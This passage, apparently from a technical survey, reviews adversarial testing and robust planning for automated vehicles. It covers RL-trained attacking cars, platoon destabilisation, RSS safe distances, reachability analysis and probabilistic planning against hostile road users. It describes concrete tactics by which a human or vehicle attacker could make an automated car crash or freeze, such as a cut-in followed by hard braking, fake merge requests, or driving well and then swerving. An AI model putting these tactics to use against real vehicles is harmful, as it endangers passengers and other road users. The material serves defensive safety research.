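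In 7,000 simulated tests, the tool found 341 violations, 219 with openpilot and 122 with Autoware. In about 73% of the violations, the target vehicle hit another vehicle, a person or a fixed object. In most of the rest, it left its lane without hitting anything. Openpilot is a driver-assistance system, so a human should be watching the road, and an alert driver might have prevented some of its crashes.

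Few of these attacks exploited planning rules. Song and colleagues sorted the violations into 28 groups of similar manoeuvres and looked for the cause of each. In 13 groups, the attacking car blocked the target's view. In 10, the target's perception software made a mistake, such as losing track of an obstacle or wrongly predicting another car's path. The other five groups came from planning errors, all in Autoware. Three of those came from a badly chosen setting, a parameter value of zero that made the planner skip a step that would have slowed the car. When the researchers changed the value to 3 and replayed one of the attacks, the car braked in time.

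One of the perception failures shows how easily the categories overlap. The attacker begins to cut in near a stopped police car, steers back, brakes and then passes it. The target detected both vehicles correctly but applied the attacker's predicted turn to the police car. It therefore expected the police car to move out of the way, and drove into it. The feint caused a wrong prediction, as in the previous section, but the prediction was about a vehicle that had not moved.

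The attacks were also fragile. When Song and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the attacker's commands, about a quarter still worked. They take this as a sign that a human driver could carry out the attacks. But the high failure rate could equally be reassuring, especially as the attacker had already practised against the target's own software.

### Attackers that learn by trial and error

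More recent testers train the attacking car by reinforcement learning, and the reward they choose determines what kind of attacker they get. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) give the attacker 1 point if only the target crashes, 0.5 if both crash and −1 if only the attacker does, so the attacker prefers to survive but will accept a shared crash. They then retrained the target against this attacker, after which it lasted longer and earned more reward on a simulated motorway. It is unclear whether the retrained target would cope with an attacker trained differently.

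Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, made the attacker's hostility adjustable. Leaving out penalties and the reward for collisions, the attacker's reward is:

r = sin(α) × disruption + cos(α) × own progress

The angle α sets the balance between the attacker's two aims, from only its own journey at 0 degrees to only disruption at 90 degrees. The attacker earns disruption points when the target almost stops, when the attacker brakes sharply near the target, and when it sits in the target's path. Guo and colleagues used five values of α. The middle value weights the two aims equally, and the highest gives disruption about six times as much weight as the journey.

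A planner based on fixed rules completed every trip at the second level, 72% at the third and none at the fourth. Its collision rate rose from 0% to 28% and then 96%. The attacker's incentives also change between these levels. It loses a point for a collision at the two lowest levels but gains one from the third level upwards. These results do not necessarily show the planner reaching its limit, because a car rewarded for ramming others will usually manage to hit them whatever the planner does.

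The lower levels reveal more about needless stops. One of the learned planners had no collisions at the lowest level or the second, yet it completed only 62% of its trips at the lowest level and 46% at the second. The attacker was barely hostile at the lowest level, so the planner itself probably caused some of the failures. A test that counted only collisions would have missed them all.

### Whether the target could have avoided the crash

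A collision count does not distinguish crashes caused by poor planning from crashes that nobody could have prevented. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s when another cuts in ahead of it at 5 m/s. If the gap is 20 metres, the car behind can avoid a collision by braking gently, at 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s². If the gap is 5 metres, it must brake at 10 m/s² from the first instant, which is about the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road.

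A target that cannot react inflates the count further. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks by up to three cars, one to cause the crash and the others to close off escape routes. The attacks succeeded in 92.6% of scenes when the target repeated a recorded drive, and in 39.0% when a learned driving policy controlled it. An earlier version of the method caused collisions in 92.8% of scenes, but the intended car caused the crash without a pile-up or a broken traffic rule in only 68.8% of scenes.

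Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, put the question of avoidability directly. Their system, CARS, trains an attacking car to cause a collision and then replays the encounter. The attacker follows exactly the same path, but a model of a careful and competent driver now controls the target's speed. The model comes from the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. Write C = 1 for a collision and C = 0 for none. The collision counts against the tested vehicle if

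C(tested vehicle) = 1 and C(careful driver) = 0

By this standard, 88.7% of the collisions that CARS produced in city driving counted against the tested vehicle. For three other methods of generating dangerous scenes, the shares were 7.3%, 21.1% and 44.8%. The remaining collisions don't show whether the planner drove badly.

The share of crashes that the target could have avoided depends on which model of a careful driver is used. It was 79.7% with a Japanese model and 97.1% with a third model. Under all three models, the target could have avoided the crash in 73.8% of cases. At roundabouts, the main model's share fell to 57.5%. That model can only brake along the target's original path and cannot steer away, and vehicles at roundabouts often approach from the side.

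Interaction attacks raise a deeper difficulty, because the replay holds the attacker's path fixed, while a real attacker would respond to the careful driver. In the overtaking simulation described earlier, a target that braked unexpectedly might escape a recording of the attacker but not the attacker himself, who would brake too. The test therefore shows only that a better response to this particular path existed. To find out whether a better planner would have defeated the attacker, the test would have to let him adapt to it. The word "responsibility" also needs care, because a driver who deliberately causes a crash is to blame for it even if the target could have braked.

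Before testing, Liu and colleagues at Mcity assess whether a collision is avoidable in each cut-in by comparing the braking required with how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. If a case requires harder braking than any of those drivers managed, they class it as infeasible and leave it out. The remaining cases range from low to high risk, and a collision in any of three runs counts as a failure. The result is easier to interpret than a crash rate against an unrestrained attacker, but the test excludes the encounters that a determined saboteur would try hardest to create.

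None of these collision tests would penalise a car that never moved. Testers also need something like Wan and colleagues' invariants or Kim and colleagues' time limit, because otherwise the planner that scores as safest will be the easiest to stop.

### Lines of vehicles that follow one another

An attacker who influences one car may also influence the cars behind it. When a driver slows, the driver behind reacts slightly late and often has to slow more. The next driver does the same, and a small dip in speed can become a traffic jam. Engineers call a line of vehicles string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass down the line.

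A simple adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead, might choose its acceleration like this:

a = k_p (gap − h v) + k_v (v_ahead − v)

Here v is the car's own speed, v_ahead is the speed of the vehicle in front, and h is the desired gap in seconds. The constants k_p and k_v determine how strongly the car corrects its distance and its speed. Now let the vehicle ahead speed up and slow down in a regular wave, and let G be the follower's swing in speed divided by the swing ahead. The line is string stable if G is at most 1 for waves of every length. For this formula, that requires

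k_p h² + 2 k_v h ≥ 2

With k_p = 0.25 and k_v = 0.5, a gap of 1 second gives 1.25, so some waves grow. The fastest-growing wave repeats about every 22 seconds and grows by 5.7% at each vehicle. A gap of 1.5 seconds gives 2.06, so every wave shrinks. The table shows what happens when the first vehicle varies its speed by 1 m/s either way over the same 22-second period.

| Gap | First vehicle | Tenth follower | Twentieth follower |
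|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
| 1.5 seconds | 1 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.4 m/s |

The attacker in this example never accelerates or brakes at more than 0.3 m/s², which no passenger would notice. Varying its speed by 1 m/s is only a nuisance, but varying it by 5 m/s would make the twentieth follower's speed vary by 15 m/s. Real cars also react with a delay, which makes the variations grow even more.

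Cars on sale have had this weakness. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (2021), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues analysed seven models from 2018 and found that none was string stable. In an experiment with a line of identical cars and no attacker, a 6 mph drop in speed at the front grew to 25 mph, at which point the last car's cruise control switched itself off.

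A platoon is a line of automated vehicles that drive close together to save fuel and road space. A hostile member can do more harm than an ordinary driver in front. Dadras, Gerdes and Sharma (2015) showed mathematically in *Vehicular Platooning in an Adversarial Environment* that one vehicle, in any position, can make a platoon oscillate violently enough to crash. It changes the constants in its own control formula and then moves at the rhythm that the others respond to most strongly. An attacker might instead want only to waste other people's fuel. Gerdes, Winstead and Heaslip (2013) calculated in *CPS: An Efficiency-Motivated Attack Against Autonomous Vehicular Transportation* that small movements by one vehicle could raise its neighbours' energy use by 20% to 300%.

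The effect is weaker in ordinary traffic. Gunter, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Compromised ACC Vehicles Can Degrade Current Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Performance While Remaining Stealthy Against Detection*, simulated a busy American motorway on which some cars with adaptive cruise control braked at random. In moderate congestion, average speed fell by just over 7%. The simulated attacker had tampered with the cars' software in the supply chain, so those cars were hacked, but the drivers around them were responding only to real braking. A detector that examined the cars' movements could not distinguish the compromised cars from normal traffic, and it would presumably do no better against owners who braked on purpose.

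Cooperative vehicles that open a gap when another vehicle asks to merge give an attacker another rule to exploit without hacking anything. In a line of cars travelling at 25 metres per second with 1-second gaps, a follower has to widen its gap by 30 metres to admit a 5-metre car with 25 metres on either side, for instance by driving 3 m/s slower for ten seconds. The attacker asks to merge, waits for the gap and stays in his own lane. He reports his position and speed truthfully, and only his stated intention to merge is false. If he repeats the request every 22 seconds or so, the slowing also grows along the line. On a road without radio messages, an attacker might achieve the same by indicating and drifting slightly towards the line.

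The cars could ignore anyone who has wasted several gaps, but this would also affect honest drivers who change their minds, and a new attacker would have no record of wasting gaps. Longer gaps between the cars would damp the disturbance whoever causes it, but would reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. At 25 metres per second, a lane of 5-metre cars carries 3,000 an hour with 1-second gaps and about 2,100 with 1.5-second gaps.

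## Planning for every motion another road user could make

Robust planning aims to keep a vehicle safe for every motion that other road users could make within stated limits. Engineers set limits on how hard another car could brake, accelerate and turn, and software works out everywhere the car could go. The automated vehicle then follows only plans that leave it a way out in every case. The safety check doesn't depend on predicting what the other driver will do, so a feint can't weaken it. But the check holds only if other road users stay within the limits, and setting wide limits makes the automated vehicle very cautious.

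### Everywhere another car could be

A reachable set contains all the positions and speeds that a road user could attain within a given time. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². If it brakes as hard as it can, it stops after 25 metres. If it accelerates as hard as it can, it covers 73.5 metres in three seconds. After three seconds it could be anywhere on a stretch of road 48.5 metres long, and after five seconds the stretch is 112.5 metres long.

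Engineers call this a forward reachable set because the calculation runs forwards from the present. If U is the set of accelerations available to the other car, then

R(t) = every state the car can reach at time t using accelerations in U

Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tested the approach with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. Their safety condition is that the area the automated vehicle occupies never overlaps the area that others could occupy:

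O_own(t) ∩ O_other(t) = ∅ for every time t

Software usually calculates a slightly larger set of positions than another road user could actually reach, because simple shapes are quicker to work with. This error makes the vehicle more cautious rather than less safe.

The condition is extremely demanding when applied to a fixed plan. A follower that plans to hold 20 m/s for five seconds will travel 100 metres, while the car ahead might stop within 25, so the plan needs a gap of 75 metres, which is more than drivers leave in a city. The calculation ignores that the follower would brake when it saw the car ahead slow down.

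### States from which an attacker can force a collision

Backward reachability starts from a collision and works back to find every state from which the other driver could force one, however well the automated car responds. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018) states that the backward calculation is less conservative because it takes the car's responses into account.

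Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, treat the encounter as a game of pursuit, in which the other car tries to collide and the automated car tries to escape. Let z describe the situation between them: their relative position and angle, and both speeds. V(z) is the smallest clearance that the pursuer can force against the best possible replies, and it is negative if the cars overlap. The states to avoid are

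{ z : V(z) ≤ 0 }

The computer starts with the clearance at the end of the encounter and steps backwards in time. At each step it calculates

min over d, max over u, of ∇V(z) · f(z, u, d)

where u is the automated car's control, d is the other car's, and f is the rate at which the situation changes. The result is how fast V changes when the pursuer does its worst and the automated car does its best.

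In the car-following example, suppose the automated car reacts instantly and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 50 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 25, so the driver ahead can force a collision from any gap below 25 metres, a third of the gap required under the fixed plan.

The drawback of planning for every possible motion is the amount of calculation. Li and colleagues describe two cars with only five numbers, but the problem still takes hours to solve, so they store the answers in a table before the car sets off. Each additional vehicle adds more numbers, and the calculation grows so fast that an exact solution for a busy junction is infeasible.

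A controller that takes over at the edge of the unsafe set and brakes or swerves as hard as possible would let an attacker provoke violent reactions. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance* describes a gentler method. When V falls below a small buffer, the planner keeps control but may choose only actions that preserve safety.

### An escape route in every plan

Fail-safe planning provides most of the same benefit using forward sets. The car can plan around what others will probably do, as long as it can always switch to an emergency manoeuvre, called a fail-safe trajectory, that is safe whatever they do. Magdici and Althoff developed an early version in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, in which the manoeuvre brings the car to a stop. The safety check in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires the fail-safe trajectory to stay clear of all areas that other traffic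 could occupy in the worst case.

In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the car starts in a safe state with an escape that the software has already verified. At each planning step, the software looks for a new plan that also ends in a verified escape. The car follows the new plan if there is one. Otherwise, it carries out the escape from the previous step, which is still valid because it allowed for everything other road users could have done since. A car that starts safely therefore stays safe as long as the limits hold.

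A follower that commits to driving at 20 m/s for half a second before it might have to brake at 4 m/s² needs a gap of 10 + 50 − 25 = 35 metres. This is much closer to the 25 metres from the backward calculation than to the 75 metres from the fixed plan.

The software has to check the escape all the way to a safe state, and a gentle escape takes longer to get there. Braking to a stop from 20 m/s takes five seconds at 4 m/s² and ten seconds at 2 m/s². During the extra time, the areas that others could occupy keep growing, so a gentle escape is harder to verify. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that uses reachability to check driving decisions proposed by a large language model, requires the escape to end in an "invariably safe state", one that stays safe indefinitely. On a motorway, this can mean handing over to a cruise control that engineers have proved correct, rather than stopping.

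### The safe distance, worked through

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all then at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned this kind of reasoning into driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted to prove safety formally because test drives can't supply enough evidence. Showing that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours takes about 30 billion miles of driving, and the miles must be driven again after any change to the planning software. Few of those miles would include an attacker, which strengthens the case for a proof.

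The central formula gives the gap that a rear car must keep from the car in front:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum possible acceleration during that time. Once the rear car responds, it brakes at a rate of at least b_r, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

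In this example, one car follows another, both at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers up to 10.375 metres and reaches up to 21.5 m/s. From that speed it needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.375 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

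If the gap between two cars in the same lane falls below this distance, the rear car may accelerate at no more than 3 m/s² for half a second, then must brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped while the gap is too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that obeys these rules never hits the car in front, unless the front car reverses or brakes harder than b_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the rule for distances along the road with a theorem prover, a program that verifies every step of a proof, and confirmed that no collision can occur under the rule's assumptions.

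Now suppose a car in the next lane, also travelling at 20 m/s, cuts in 15 metres ahead. RSS counts a situation as dangerous only when the cars are too close both along the road and sideways. The gap along the road was already too short and the sideways gap became too short last, so both cars must first stop moving towards each other sideways. The automated car is driving straight, so it has nothing to correct. The other driver should abandon the move, and breaks the rules by completing it.

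The automated car must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, and it must get out of the dangerous situation. RSS lets it plan this manoeuvre assuming that the intruder keeps its current acceleration, which is zero here. If the car responds after half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s² for 1.2 seconds, it is travelling at 15.2 m/s with a gap of almost 18 metres. That gap is enough at the two vehicles' speeds, so the danger is over in 1.7 seconds. To return to 20 m/s behind the intruder, the car has to drop back until the gap is 43 metres, and it loses 28 metres, or 1.4 seconds of travel, in doing so.

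A hostile driver could brake at 8 m/s² as soon as he is in the lane. If the automated car brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits his car about 2.3 seconds later with a speed difference of 11 m/s. Braking at roughly 7 m/s² would avoid the crash, and RSS requires this if the car can do it, because the duty to evade allows braking of up to 8 m/s². If the gap is less than 10 metres, even braking at 8 m/s² isn't enough, and the car can avoid the crash only by steering. If it can't steer away either, RSS holds the other driver responsible, but that doesn't protect the passengers.

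### What the guarantee covers

Within the limits, the attacker's intentions make no difference. A driver 43 metres ahead who brakes at 8 m/s² can't cause a rear-end collision with a car that follows the rules, whether he brakes for a dog or out of malice, and however he drove beforehand. *SanDRA* shows how a planner can use forecasts without giving up this protection. It uses other vehicles' most likely trajectories to check compliance with traffic rules, but checks for collisions against everything those vehicles could do. A feint might cause it to choose a worse manoeuvre, but the car would still have a way to avoid a collision.

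The limits a planner assumes for other road users are a design choice. If the car ahead has racing brakes and can decelerate at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the safe distance is 48 metres, and a car that keeps 43 could be five metres too close.

Many limits come from the law rather than physics. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* offers "legal safety", meaning that the automated vehicle causes no accident as long as others obey traffic rules. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes reachable areas that exclude any behaviour for which only the other driver would be to blame. Turlej (2023), in *Real-Time Generation of Safe Trajectories for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, guards against "reasonably foreseeable" worst cases.

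Without such restrictions, ordinary driving would be impossible. Two cars that meet on a two-way road may pass with only 1.7 metres between their sides. A driver who swerves with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² crosses that space in 0.9 seconds. In that time, two cars each travelling at 20 m/s get 37 metres closer. A planner that allowed for this swerve would never let the car meet oncoming traffic. Designers therefore assume that oncoming drivers keep to their side, and the guarantee does not cover someone who is willing to break that rule. It also does not cover the attacker in the overtaking simulation if the planner assumes that overtaken drivers keep a steady speed.

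Several attackers together are harder to guard against than one. Suppose one cuts in 8 metres ahead and brakes hard while another drives alongside. The target could escape the first by changing lanes and the second by staying in its own lane. A planner that checks the other vehicles one at a time finds an escape from each, but no manoeuvre escapes both. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) warns that once a car is close to danger among several others, there may be no manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The planner therefore has to avoid getting into such positions.

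RSS also sets a separate limit on the automated car's acceleration for each nearby car, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. If everyone follows the rules, no group of cars can cause a collision, so a team of attackers can cause one only if at least one of them breaks the rules. If one does, the automated car may be unable to escape. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car boxed in on a motorway, which cannot guarantee its own safety. They accept this risk because the only way to rule it out would be to keep the car parked.

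A calculation that includes all the attackers at once would, in principle, close this gap. Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021) began to study car following as a game with several adversaries in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*. Different ways of modelling the other cars produced very different behaviour, so the right formulation is unsettled.

### How protection makes a car easier to stop

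Cars need more road space when they plan for more extreme behaviour by other road users. The table shows the same calculation for two cars at 20 m/s, with different values for the front car's maximum braking. The last column assumes a steady stream of 5-metre cars, all keeping the minimum gap.

| Hardest braking assumed | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 35 m | 1,800 |
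| 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m | 1,350 |
| No limit | 68 m | 980 |

The bottom row covers the case where the car ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that planning for this case would not allow a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values. Longer gaps also leave more room for other road users to cut in, and each cut-in makes the automated vehicle drop back again.

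In tighter spaces, the reachable sets of other road users can cover every path. This is the freezing robot problem, described earlier for a car that always gives way to pedestrians, but here it arises from geometry. A pedestrian who stands one metre from the car's path and can move at 3 m/s can reach it in a third of a second, less than the half-second the car needs to respond. The car cannot rule out a collision however slowly it drives, so a planner required to do so would never drive past anyone standing at the kerb. Li and colleagues similarly write that a car that always assumes the worst about surrounding traffic "can hardly operate normally".

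An attacker can stop a car that plans this way without hitting anything or coming very close. They only need to stand or drive where their reachable set covers the car's remaining paths. Stricter protection against collisions makes this easier. If the planner assumes that others can accelerate sideways at up to 4 m/s², a road user 1.7 metres away could touch the car in 0.9 seconds. With an assumed limit of 0.5 m/s², the same move takes 2.6 seconds, which gives the car time to get past.

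The blocked car also breaks none of its rules by standing still. A fail-safe planner that can't verify a new plan carries out its last escape plan, which often ends in a stop. Under RSS, a stationary car may not set off while the gap ahead is too short. An attacker who stops in front of the car can therefore hold it there for as long as he stays and it can't go round him. The needless stops that testers provoked in existing software came mostly from cautious settings, but these stops would follow from the safety guarantee itself.

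Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected the most cautious interpretation of careful driving, under which a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because they judged that it would block traffic in most places. Their model, RSS, lets the car rely on the driver behind to respond reasonably, so a hostile driver can still obstruct it by refusing to do so.

### Smaller sets, and an attacker who behaves well at first

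The obvious way to make planning less conservative is to give well-behaved drivers smaller reachable sets. The safety of this approach depends on whether an attacker can behave well to get a smaller set and then move outside it.

Li and colleagues sorted driving into six modes, such as steady driving, braking and turning left, using 4,276 data points from predicted trajectories at a junction and a roundabout. Each mode has its own range of accelerations and turning rates, and its own table of unsafe states. While the car runs, the software forecasts the other driver's path, picks the mode that fits and uses its table. If none fits, it uses a table based on the car's full physical abilities. In simulations with two cars, the method largely avoided collisions and interfered less with the automated car's original driving.

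An attacker could defeat this approach by driving steadily until the target has come closer than the full table would allow. When the attacker suddenly accelerates or turns, the software switches to the full table, but the target may already be in a position where the attacker can force a collision. Under the safe-distance formula, if gentle driving led the software to plan for braking of at most 5 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap would fall from 43 metres to 28. If the driver ahead then braked at 8 m/s², a car that responded after half a second and braked at 4 m/s² would hit the vehicle in front. It would have to brake at about 4.6 m/s² to stop in time, which most cars can do on a dry road.

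*Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a learned forecast and a game-theoretic model of how people behave to adjust the degree of caution while the car is driving. On real driving data, this reduced conservatism without weakening the safety check, given "reasonable assumptions on human behaviors". Those assumptions fail for an attacker, who should be able to make the car less cautious if he can appear to be about to yield.

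Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, learn the limits of each driver's motion from observed behaviour. Their software records a nearby car's accelerations along the road and sideways, fits the smallest ellipse that contains them all, and calculates where the car could go with any acceleration inside it. If the driver later accelerates in a way that falls outside the ellipse, the software expands it to include the new observation. The planner computes an efficient trajectory and a backup together, and the backup must stay clear of everywhere the software calculates the other car could go. Yang and colleagues report that the method significantly improved efficiency and comfort while maintaining safety, in simulations and in experiments with real vehicles.

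The update rule only ever enlarges this ellipse, so a neighbour can't shrink it by driving well. Its weakness is that the initial estimate can be too small. Suppose that estimate allows a neighbour a sideways acceleration of 0.3 m/s². Over three seconds he could then move 1.35 metres, less than the 1.7 metres between the cars, so the target may drive beside him. If he has driven smoothly until then and swerves at 4 m/s², he reaches the target in 0.9 seconds. The ellipse grows at the first measurement of the swerve, which leaves the target well under a second to react. Yang and colleagues note that their method matches a worst-case analysis only if the initial data include the worst-case accelerations. But an ellipse that starts that large and never shrinks is no less conservative than the worst-case analysis.

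The same rule also allows the opposite attack. A driver who swerves once, at a harmless distance, enlarges his own ellipse, so the target vehicle gives him more room from then on, and he can use that room to delay it. Letting the ellipse shrink after a period of calm driving would end this problem, but it would also help an attacker who is willing to wait.

Two papers from September 2026 focus on the time it takes to calculate reachable sets. Das and Ornik (2026) observe in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* that a planner often needs to know only how far another vehicle could move towards it. Their method picks the vehicle model that reaches furthest in that direction and calculates only that model's set. This took 0.154 seconds, compared with 0.457 for the full calculation, and the resulting distance was within 5% of the full result.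 In a simulation at model-car scale, a robot used the method to steer around two moving vehicles and reach its goal.

The sets are also smaller because the method assumes that the other vehicle's acceleration will stay within 0.48 m/s² of its current value, although the simulated vehicles can accelerate at 1.4 m/s². A vehicle that has been driving at a steady speed could therefore travel 1.25 metres further during the 1.65-second forecast than the set allows, ignoring the allowance for measurement and model errors. That is more than the safety margin of 0.28 metres. Frequent replanning limits this gap, because the robot takes new measurements every 0.4 seconds, and in that time a vehicle that accelerates without warning gains only 7 centimetres on the assumed limit.

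Das and Ornik also point out that their set doesn't enclose every possible motion. It extends far towards the robot but much less far in other directions. Someone trying to block a car would drive to where it is going, and the calculation may underestimate motion in that direction. An attacker could also benefit from using more vehicles. Processing two nearby vehicles takes 0.31 seconds, which fits within the 0.4-second cycle, but three would take 0.46 seconds, although faster code would probably solve this.

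*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that generates many random plans, calculates bounds on where each could take the vehicle, and discards any that might break a safety constraint. The planner reduced safety violations by more than 99% in a racing simulation and drove a model race car without a crash. Engineers fix the allowance for disturbances in advance, so an attacker can't shrink the bounds by behaving well. But these disturbances are differences between the mathematical model and the real vehicle, so the guarantee covers only the car's own motion. Covering other drivers would require a separate bound on what they might do.

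When there are too many vehicles to treat equally, a planner can rank them by danger and prioritize the constraints for the most dangerous. This extends backward reachability to busier scenes without solving the whole game at once. How well it resists a patient attacker depends on how the ranking works. If the ranking reflects only current distance and speed, an accomplice could hang back at an ordinary speed and stay low in the ranking until another car had used up the target's room to move. A ranking based on what each vehicle could do within the next few seconds would be harder to exploit, but it would also rank more vehicles as dangerous and bring back some of the caution it was meant to avoid.

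## Planning with probabilities when someone may be hostile

Probabilistic planning weights each possible motion of other road users by how likely it is. Unlike worst-case planning, it lets a car drive past a pedestrian at the kerb, because the pedestrian is very unlikely to leap into the road. The car's safety then depends on the probabilities, which come from traffic with almost no attackers.

### Expected cost and chance constraints

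The simplest method gives every outcome a cost and picks the plan with the lowest average. If u is a plan, Y_i a possible motion of the other road user and c the cost when the two occur together, the planner chooses the u that

minimises E[c(u, Y)] = Σ P(Y_i) c(u, Y_i)

Suppose an automated car meets another car at a junction, and the other car will yield with probability 0.9. The automated car's planner assigns crossing first a penalty of 0 if the other car yields and 200 if it doesn't, and assigns waiting a penalty of 15. Crossing has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the automated car waits. If the probability of yielding rises to 0.95, the expected penalty falls to 10 and the automated car goes.

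An average can accept a serious risk in return for enough saved time, so many planners add a chance constraint:

P(distance to the other vehicle ≥ d_safe) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the highest probability of coming too close that the designers will accept.

*Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Börve, Murgovski and Laine, 2025) compares chance constraints with robust planning at a simulated junction without traffic rules. Two articulated lorries approach at 20 km/h, each 15 metres from the crossing point, and the human driver of one is equally likely at the start to brake or keep going. The robust planner never crossed first. With ε, the allowed probability of violating the constraint, set at 5%, the best chance-constrained planner crossed first in 50% of 10,000 runs and came closer than the safety margin of about 0.6 metres in 4.9%.

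That planner applied the 5% limit to each time step separately, so the total risk over a seven-step plan could in principle reach 35%. A risk limit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers. A stricter version applied the limit to the whole plan. It came too close in 1.7% of runs and still crossed first in 48%.

The planners in the junction test used the driver's true probabilities. In a second test, a lane change in dense traffic, they used probabilities learned from 100 simulated drives. They succeeded in 77% to 81% of runs, compared with 69% for the robust planner, and there were no collisions. But each planner had only 100 runs, and a planner with a true collision rate of 3% would complete that many without a collision about one time in 20. Börve and colleagues acknowledge that the planners lose their probabilistic guarantee when the probabilities are learned.

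### The rare motion, chosen on purpose

Suppose that one driver in 10,000 cuts in and immediately brakes as hard as possible. An accurate forecast gives this a probability of 0.01%, and a planner with a limit of 0.1% may ignore it. That is reasonable in ordinary traffic, but an attacker who has chosen this manoeuvre will perform it every time, so a forecast for drivers in general does not predict his behaviour.

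*Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about attacks in general. Attackers act strategically, so a disturbance that works is no longer a rare corner case once they discover it. According to *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025), learned forecasts also underestimate how often people jaywalk and run red lights even without hostile intent, because the training data contains so few examples.

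One response is to require the chance constraint to hold for every probability distribution close to the forecast. *U-OBCA* (2026) does this for uncertain positions and orientations. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the forecast gives a car a 100% chance of staying in its lane, and a swerve would put it 3 metres to the side, then including distributions within 3 centimetres of the forecast covers a 1% chance of the swerve. Covering an attacker who always swerves requires raising that limit to 3 metres, which makes the planner at least as cautious as one that guards against the swerve however unlikely it is.

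The alternative is to estimate how likely the other person is to be hostile. Suppose that going costs 0 if a pedestrian behaves normally and 1,000 if he is hostile, while waiting always costs 5. If p is the probability of hostility, the car goes only if

1,000p < 5, or p < 0.5%

An attacker who wants a collision has to behave like everybody else to keep the car's estimate below 0.5% until the car can no longer stop. If the estimate is 0.1%, the planner calculates the expected cost of going as 1, although the true cost with this pedestrian is 1,000.

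An attacker who wants to delay the car has to push its estimate of the probability of hostility above 0.5%, which may take a single step. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is hostile, and a sudden movement towards the kerb is ten times as common among hostile pedestrians as among the rest. The movement raises the odds of hostility from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. Going now has an expected cost of 10, compared with 5 for waiting, so the car waits. If the attacker repeats the movement whenever the estimate falls, the car may wait three times at a total cost of 15, more than the expected cost of going at the start. A planner that treats each wait as a fresh decision doesn't take this total into account.

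Changing the costs helps one attacker and hinders the other. If a collision has a cost of 10,000, the threshold is 0.05% and the car waits for every pedestrian, including the 999 harmless ones. Lowering that cost to 400 raises the threshold to 1.25%, and the car drives on despite the sudden movement.

### Mixing ordinary and hostile forecasts

Zhao and Soatto's planner evaluates each plan against hypothetical hostile behaviour and gives that behaviour a fixed weight instead of estimating the probability of hostility.

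The forecasts come from a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove random noise that engineers have added to recorded trajectories. To make a forecast, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until a plausible trajectory remains. Zhao and Soatto trained theirs on about 160,000 recorded scenes of ordinary driving.

To make a hostile forecast, the software finds the road user whose predicted path comes closest to the car's planned path. At each cleaning step, it nudges that road user's trajectory towards the plan, reducing

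L = (1/H) Σ ‖s_other(h) − s_car(h)‖

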